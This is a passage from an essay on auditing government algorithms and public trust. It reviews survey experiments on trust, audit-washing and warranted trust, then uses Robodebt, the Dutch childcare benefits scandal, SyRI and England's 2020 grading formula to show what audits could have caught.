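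*Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by the AI company OwnYourAI of interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay people, reports that both groups preferred independent certifiers. The lay people wanted a check every year, while the experts wanted one after each update. If an office can afford only one kind of check, checking after each update makes more sense because faults tend to cluster around changes, but a yearly check is easier to explain to the public.

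Citizens have good reason to care who the auditor is. Leidorf-Tidå and König point out in *Designing for trust* that most people lack both the expertise and the information to evaluate an AI system, so they must rely on intermediaries. It is less clear which intermediaries they prefer. In a Chinese experiment on welfare decisions involving AI, 978 participants considered citizens more legitimate than political leaders or experts in the role of demanding accountability, although the researchers had expected experts to do best. Results from China may not carry over to democracies with independent audit offices, but an office could cheaply test whether adding a citizens' panel to an audit makes people more willing to believe it.

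Public support for an AI system also depends on which agency uses it. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked 4,200 American adults about AI in policing. Participants were clearly more supportive when their local sheriff used the AI than when the FBI did, and more willing to pay taxes or share personal data for it. Information about whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use the tool well made no difference. So the public may not react when GAO reports that the tax service lacks skilled staff for its AI tools, even though that finding is a good reason to trust the tools less.

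### Accuracy, appeals and explanations

A ministry with a limited budget might win more acceptance by improving the model or explaining its decisions than by paying for an audit. In *Citizens' acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) used a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in Britain to compare several features of AI systems that process visa and parking permit applications. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025), a plan for a similar experiment, reports that accuracy had the largest effect on which system people chose in the 2023 study, while transparency and human involvement had modest effects. Horvath and colleagues also found that a right of appeal increased both acceptance and perceived fairness.

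How much accuracy matters to people may depend on how researchers describe it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons discusses two studies of medical diagnosis. Accuracy mattered most in one, while human involvement and explanations mattered more in the other, which described accuracy only in vague terms such as "somewhat better" than a doctor. An audit report that gives the error rate may therefore influence readers more than one that calls the system reliable.

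In a German survey of 2,661 people about predictive policing and skin cancer prediction, however, trust in the organisation using a system affected acceptance much more than the system's performance did. Conjoint experiments may exaggerate the role of accuracy because they show people an accuracy figure as they choose.

Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, report two experiments in which explaining a police algorithm's recommendations increased trust and changed behaviour that depends on trust. Any form of explanation had this effect, and they suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

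*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) revisits Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's experiments in the Netherlands, which tested two kinds of transparency, explaining a decision and making the algorithm accessible to outsiders. One scenario involved a refused visa and the other a suspicion of welfare fraud. In the original experiments, explanation raised trust more than access. Some of the effect extended to the official who made the decision, but the results were not consistent across the two scenarios.

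That comparison is discouraging for anyone who hopes audits will win trust, because giving outsiders access is much of what an audit requires. The result is understandable, since a refused applicant wants to know why they were refused, and an audit report explains how a system treats thousands of people. But an audit can show that a model flags older people too often, which an older claimant couldn't learn from an explanation of their own case.

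These studies used different scales and scenarios, so they can't establish exactly how an audit ranks against an appeal or an explanation. They do suggest that people respond more readily to safeguards they could use themselves.

### Trust in the system, the agency and the decision

Everett, Claessens and colleagues argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that "trust in AI" refers to more than one thing. A claimant might trust a fraud model's calculations but not the ministry that set its threshold. Another might trust both and still refuse to accept losing a benefit.

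Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured attitudes to government as well as to AI. They showed 1,198 people in Britain three descriptions each, on taxes, welfare and bail. Some described the work as officials do it now, and others described AI doing it with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added the drawback that the system was hard to understand, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that the state would come to depend on it.

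Reading about the benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions from 4.14 to 4.50. When participants also read about any of the three drawbacks, the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4, and trust in government fell below its level when participants read about human officials. About two-thirds of participants then wanted the state to use less AI.

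Learning about a system can therefore change how people see the whole government. An audit that found a welfare model impossible to explain might lower trust in the tax office too. The experiment does not show that a reassuring audit would raise trust, because no participant read that an auditor had examined a drawback and found it under control.

Whether people accept a decision that goes against them is the hardest outcome to study, and none of these experiments measured it among people who had just received such a decision. Waldman and Martin asked onlookers about decisions in general, and Grimmelikhuijsen's participants only read about a refusal. Tyler's work on courts suggests that fair procedures do more than anything else to make people accept decisions. If so, an audit can help only indirectly, because it does not give an individual claimant a hearing. It might, for example, reveal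 that an office rejects every appeal without reading it.

### Audit washing

The American results also show that oversight can make a program seem more legitimate without making it more accurate. Waldman and Martin varied the program's error rate separately from its oversight, so the overseer in their descriptions never prevented any mistakes. Moving from no notice or oversight to a hired professional still raised perceived legitimacy by about 34 points, while every extra ten percentage points of errors lowered it by about 11. On those averages, a program that was wrong 40% of the time and had an overseer would seem about as legitimate as one that was wrong 10% of the time and had none.

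A public body could exploit this by hiring an overseer with no power or commissioning an audit with easy criteria, which is the main danger of audit-washing. Vendors have similar temptations. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) observe in *Don't Trust the Process* that competition may lead AI developers to overstate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they work.

Doubts about auditing as a source of trust predate AI audits. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" and argued that auditors do look for fraud but mainly produce comfort. Mökander draws a partly hopeful lesson from Power, that regular and open procedures can help parties with competing interests trust one another. But the ritual may reassure people even when the auditor has examined very little. Some safety audits have become box-ticking exercises,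 which can make accidents more likely by giving staff a false sense of security.

Certificates may have a similar effect on people who use AI. OwnYourAI summarises an experiment in which participants reported slightly less vigilance before using a certified system than before using an uncertified one (3.67 against 3.87). If benefits officers reacted in the same way, certifying a system would weaken the human review that the auditor may have relied on when approving it.

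In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that detailed auditing could damage trust, because professionals start to serve the targets instead of the people who need their help, and constant checking spreads suspicion. She also argued that audits cannot replace trust, since the public then has to trust the auditors.

O'Neill was thinking of doctors and teachers. A fraud model has no professional judgement for audits to distort, but the officials who review its output do. If auditors judged an office only by how often its officials overrode the model, and not by whether the overrides were correct, officials might override good recommendations to look independent. O'Neill's point about trusting the auditors is harder to answer, but people can judge a few audit offices by their record more easily than hundreds of systems.

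An audit could improve a ministry's conduct without any citizen knowing about it. Algorithm registers, the public lists in which government bodies describe their algorithms, may have a similar effect. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, found that the bodies disclosed information selectively and that neither watchdogs nor oversight authorities found the registers useful. But having to fill in an entry may still discipline an organisation, and Nieuwenhuizen calls the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

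### Warranted trust as the standard

The best reply to the worry about audit-washing is that audits should aim for warranted trust, even when that lowers trust in a faulty system. O'Neill also held that the goal is well-placed trust, not more trust.

How much passing an audit should raise trust in a system depends on how thorough the audit is. Suppose that 80 of every 100 government systems have no serious fault, and that auditors always pass these 80.

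| Share of faulty systems the audit catches | Systems that pass, out of 100 | Sound systems among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rubber stamp) | 100 | 80% |
| Half | 90 | 89% |
| 95% | 81 | 99% |

If someone is 80% confident that a system is sound, and it passes an audit that catches half of all faulty systems, their confidence should rise to 89%. If the audit passes every system, their confidence shouldn't change. Most citizens can't tell these audits apart, so the published result should include an estimate of how likely the audit was to catch a faulty system.

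The figures also show why rising trust is a poor measure of success. After the audit that catches half the faulty systems, the 90 that pass deserve 89% confidence and the ten that fail deserve none. The average is still 80%, because the audit only moves trust from the systems that fail to those that pass. If ministries then repair the ten that failed, 90 of the 100 systems are sound and the public has good reason to trust them more overall. If trust rises without any repairs, either people were too suspicious before or they are now reading too much into the passes.

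A certificate can also lead people to trust the wrong thing. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that the EU's law treats trustworthiness as a matter of acceptable risk. A benefits model could present an acceptable risk while the ministry that runs it ignores complaints. People who saw the model's certificate might reasonably, but wrongly, take it as approval of the ministry.

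There is little direct evidence on how people react when an audit reports a fault, but they do respond to errors. In Waldman and Martin's study, the program's average rating fell from 18 when it was wrong 10% of the time to −26 when it was wrong half the time. OwnYourAI reports that an unreliable system violated people's expectations more if it had a certificate. A ministry that overstates what a passed audit shows may therefore lose more trust later than one that admits what the auditor did not examine.

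Critical findings can also lower trust too much. Participants in the British experiment who read about the drawbacks of an AI system became less trusting of government in general, and some of that distrust might fall on offices that had done nothing wrong. Distrust may also keep people from applying for benefits they need, because they expect the system to flag them for fraud. To limit excessive distrust, an auditor can state which offices and groups the fault affected, and publish the repair as prominently as the fault.

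### From imagined systems to real ones

People may behave differently from how they answer a survey when a decision affects their own rent. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that people tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical surveys, perhaps especially for public goods. But research on immigration has found that the same factors drive survey answers and real decisions. Online panels also leave out people who struggle with websites, who may most need a benefits office to get things right.

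A single reading is also a weak test of trust, which builds over years. Half the participants in the British experiment finished the survey within six and a half minutes. An audit office earns its reputation through many reports, including critical ones that later prove correct. Kleizen and colleagues think safeguards may work more slowly, by preventing breaches of trust, even if announcing the safeguards achieves little.

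Experience of a system can teach people things that a description leaves out. One Belgian participant wrote that an office had withheld benefits because a computer had swapped a date between the participant and their mother. A promise that officials evaluate every output would probably not reassure this person. Yet experience does not always change political opinions. Having an algorithm as a boss in an experiment affected how well workers performed and how willing they were to continue, but not their support for AI in public policy. Information about AI's effects on society did change their attitudes.

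A ministry could fill much of this gap when it next publishes an audit by sending randomly chosen claimants a plain summary of the findings, good or bad, and sending others only the usual decision letter. Some months later, researchers could ask both groups how far they trust the model and the ministry. They could also compare how many refused claimants in each group appealed and how many of those appeals succeeded. If the ministry did this for several systems, including some that failed their audits, it could learn whether good findings raise trust and bad findings lower it.

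## What well-documented failures show about audits and legitimacy

Courts, parliaments and official inquiries have examined a few failed government systems in far more detail than a survey experiment could describe them. Four of the best known are Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, and the formula that set England's school grades in 2020. Only the childcare case clearly involved machine learning.

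| | How it worked | What it decided | Who was affected | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Simple arithmetic | Whether someone owed the government money, unless they could disprove it | About 433,000 people | Two court cases |
| Childcare benefits | A self-learning risk model, followed by officials applying a harsh repayment rule | Which claims officials checked | Tens of thousands of families | Pressure from journalists and MPs |
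| SyRI | Points for each warning sign, by the government's account | Whom to report as worth investigating | Residents of a few "problem districts" | A court judgment |
| School grades | A statistical formula | Pupils' final grades | Pupils across England | A public outcry within days |

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services took records of people's yearly earnings from the tax office, spread the earnings evenly over the year or another period given by the employer, and compared the result with what people had declared. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints an overview of this method by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme.

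Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of Australia's tax year, then lost her job and lived on benefits until June. While on benefits, she truthfully declared no income. The department would divide A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and get A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It would then conclude that she had hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and ask her to explain.

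She might need payslips to do so. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If she didn't reply, she got a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. She could also get a debt by replying honestly, because the department didn't warn people that if they confirmed the yearly total was correct, it would then average that total.

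Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details when something was unclear. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week. Formally, these were only requests for information, but the right to reply did little to limit the system's authority because most people didn't use it. In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people made contact, so the averaged figure was likely to become the decision for most of them. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system had a debt based on averaging.

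The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The judgment also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia) gives a higher count, more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who received a demand for information but no averaged debt.

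An auditor could have exposed the inaccuracy by checking very few cases. The department had the power to get pay records from employers and had used it in the old reviews. Even if only one debt in five was wrong, a random sample of 30 would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one wrong debt. But the department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilot.

A debt based on averaged earnings alone was unlawful even when the amount was correct, because the law required further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. An audit of outcomes would have counted such a debt as a success. Somebody had to compare the rule with the statute to find the fault.

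### The warnings

Government lawyers made that comparison before the scheme began, and others repeated it over the next five years.

| When | Who gave the warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy | Told ministers in February 2015 that the law would need to change, then told Cabinet in March that it would not |
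| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities | Defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| From 2017 | Members of the appeals tribunal, who cancelled individual debts | Corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors | Recalculated the debt of the woman who was suing, and sought another opinion |
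| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Stopped raising debts on averaging alone, in November |

The people running the scheme therefore didn't need an audit to learn that it might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. The Royal Commission also blamed the minister, Scott Morrison, for not asking why the legal warning had disappeared from the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him and three officials of corrupt conduct.

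The tribunal rulings show how an agency can lose many appeals without changing its rule. First-level rulings were not published, but an appeal by the department would have made the cases public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that not appealing protected the Department of Social Services from bad publicity. In the first of the two court cases, recalculating the claimant's debt to zero served a similar purpose, since it might have ended her case before a judge could rule on averaging.

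Complaints had revealed the fault, as McCubbins and Schwartz would have hoped, but the people who received them had promised savings and had reason to ignore them. An auditor should therefore ask for every appeal that an agency has lost or settled, grouped by reason, because a dozen rulings against the same calculation are much harder to dismiss than one.

### The check that Robodebt passed

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, carried out something close to an audit, which considered whether the scheme was legal. In April he reported many technical problems but concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available and that its rules reflected the law. Ministers then used the report to answer journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a critical Senate committee. The scheme continued for another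 31 months, more than half of the time it operated.

The phrase about available information hid the main fault, because dividing a yearly total by 26 is accurate arithmetic when that total is the only information available. A better criterion would have been whether each debt matched what the person had actually earned and been paid.

Officials also deceived the Ombudsman. His office first received a 2017 legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 warning but falsely said the scheme had changed since then. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled him.

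Deception only partly explains the result. By then the Ombudsman had two contradictory opinions, and the favourable one cited no statute or court case. He could have sought his own legal advice, or checked a few dozen debts against payslips. According to the Royal Commission, he instead accepted a lot of input from the department's staff. In 2018 he raised the legal question again, and the department persuaded him not to mention it in his next report.

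The report was probably worse than no audit, because without it ministers would have had only their own word that the scheme was lawful. The inquiry relied so heavily on the department's documents and explanations that it deserved little confidence on the legal question.

### Faithful systems and bad policies

Whether Robodebt's software was misaligned depends on the values it is judged against. It clearly was misaligned with the statute. But it carried out the averaging its designers intended, so an auditor who judged it against the department's own policy could have passed it.

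The Dutch childcare benefits scandal combined a faulty system with a harsh policy. The tax administration used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. An auditor who compared selection rates and confirmed errors by nationality could have found the unequal treatment years earlier, as auditors of other welfare-fraud models have done.

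The repayment rule was a separate fault. Under the administration's strict reading of the law, parents who had failed to pay a small part of their childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros. Families selected by an unbiased model would have faced the same rule. The highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until October 2019, so the rule might have passed even a careful legal audit.

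Here too, officials had warnings. In 2017 one of the tax administration's legal advisers wrote that the administration had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, and the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of more than 200 families. Most parents waited years for redress. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that they had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The finding about the courts matters for auditors who treat the law as a minimum standard, because judges can also get the law wrong.

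SyRI's main fault was secrecy. The system linked records from several agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including housing, debts and health insurance. According to the government, software assigned points for each warning sign, and analysts reviewed the cases above a threshold. The minister could then issue a risk report, which agencies could use for up to 20 months, though not as the sole basis for a penalty. Nobody had to tell the person it concerned that the report existed.

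In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a government may use risk profiles. It ruled against the legislation because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify intruding on people's private lives. The government called SyRI a "simple decision tree" but kept the risk indicators secret, so the judges could not check that description or whether SyRI linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. Such a link was a real risk because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, but the court did not find that the system had discriminated.

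The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had warned the government about linking data in this way, and the data protection authority had criticised an earlier project. But it took a lawsuit by civil society groups, begun in 2018, to stop SyRI. The UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty told the court that the system threatened the rights of the poorest, according to the American Society of International Law. Four local authorities had used SyRI by the time it was stopped, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

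Accurate results would not have saved the legislation, but independent auditors might have helped. The court objected to secrecy without compensating legal safeguards. It noted that no independent party reviewed projects in advance, and that the group advising the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The judgment does not establish that a confidential audit would have been enough, but it suggests that when a government keeps a system secret, its right to use that system can depend partly on independent scrutiny.

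England's 2020 school grades are the clearest case of a system that largely did what the government wanted. When that year's exams were cancelled because of Covid-19, teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the grades with a formula. Its inputs included teachers' predictions and rankings and the earlier results of current or previous pupils, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*.

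If such a formula allots one A to a class of 20, the pupil the teacher ranks second gets a B, even if she would have earned an A in the exam. The formula kept national results fairly close to those of earlier years, as the government intended. But it lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. The government soon abandoned it and let pupils have the grades their teachers had given them.

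Nobody can say how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because nobody sat the exams and some teachers had probably been generous. An auditor could have tested the formula on an earlier year and counted how many pupils it misgraded, although this would have meant guessing how teachers would have ranked them. Even a low error rate would not have answered the objection that a pupil's grade should not depend on how others at her school did in the past. Before results day, an auditor could also have shown ministers what would happen to strong pupils at schools with weak records, and asked whether they accepted that outcome.

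The Office for Statistics Regulation was an obvious candidate for that job, but shortly before the A-level results came out, it explained that regulating how public bodies use models was outside its role. Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked it for a review on 14 August, the day after the results. The regulator agreed and published its findings the following March. The review did not examine individual pupils' results or whether the government had chosen the best way to award grades, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models designed for awarding*.

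### What the institutions lost

The Australian government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the budget package that included Robodebt. Instead, the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The government announced refunds in 2020 and agreed to a settlement of about A$112 million, which a court approved in 2021. It must pay up to A$548.5 million more under another settlement, approved in June 2026.

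Compensation has been slow as well as expensive. Beach expects the last individually assessed claims to be paid by July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. People who choose a fixed payment will get A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category. The 2021 settlement had to be reopened because the Royal Commission uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Some suggested that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. An earlier audit with full access to the files could have spared many claimants the long wait for compensation.

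Few individuals have faced serious consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings against the two officials in 2026, nine and eleven years after the events. It did not refer them for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. If audits deter misconduct mainly because officials fear the consequences, as the Brazilian study suggests, this record will deter few of them.

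The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the most seats in an election two months later. The SyRI judgment removed the system's legal basis but left in place a more general power for agencies to exchange data. Dutch auditors have examined many more algorithms since then.

Among its 57 recommendations, Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use. It also recommended that agencies open their algorithms to independent experts, that tribunals publish important first-level rulings, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The last two respond most directly to what went wrong. A new audit body would need to take data and documents directly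 from an agency's systems, because otherwise officials could mislead it as easily as they could mislead the Ombudsman.

The effect on public trust is harder to establish than the cost, and the evidence here is informed opinion rather than measurement. In *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation expresses concern that the school grades had damaged confidence in statistical models, and warns that the public may reject an algorithm "regardless of how ‘right’" it is. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the regulator worries that public bodies have become less willing to use models at all.

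Comparing trust before and after a scandal would not be much better evidence. The school grades and the Dutch resignation both came during the pandemic, which also changed how people saw their governments. A stronger study would survey the same people repeatedly and compare their trust in the agency responsible with their trust in similar agencies that had no scandal. Even this might underestimate the damage if distrust spread to the other agencies.

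### The failures that nobody hears about

Famous scandals are a poor guide to how often audits work. Suppose 100 government systems each have a serious fault. Audits catch 90 of the faults before they do much harm, and the other ten become scandals. A researcher who studied only the scandals would find that the audits had failed every time.

Anderson's *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness* describes an Australian case less famous than Robodebt. In February 2023, two government agencies told the Ombudsman that one of them might have calculated benefits unlawfully before December 2020. The method differed from Robodebt's averaging. Tribunal rulings had raised the doubt, as they had with Robodebt, but this time the agencies paused about 13,000 debt reviews and sought legal advice.

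The agencies responded much better, but routine checking did not work especially well, since the problem was found more than two years after the law changed. The Royal Commission was still under way, which gave officials an unusually strong reason to be open. Without that scrutiny, a similar fault might have gone unreported.

The record also omits faults that nobody has found. A fault usually becomes a scandal only if its victims know that something went wrong and lawyers or journalists are willing to pursue it for years. Robodebt's victims at least received a demand for money, unlike a job seeker whom a search filter removes from every shortlist.

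The sample is also weak evidence on whether machine learning is more dangerous than simple rules, because governments have used simple rules for longer and judges can follow a division by 26 more easily than a model with thousands of parameters. A comparable fault in a language model might take longer to prove.

Audit offices could make the evidence less lopsided by publishing a short record of every serious fault they find, including those that agencies fix at once. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. Each record could state how long the fault lasted, how many people it affected and how it was found. Researchers could then compare faults found through audits with those found through complaints, lawsuits or the press.
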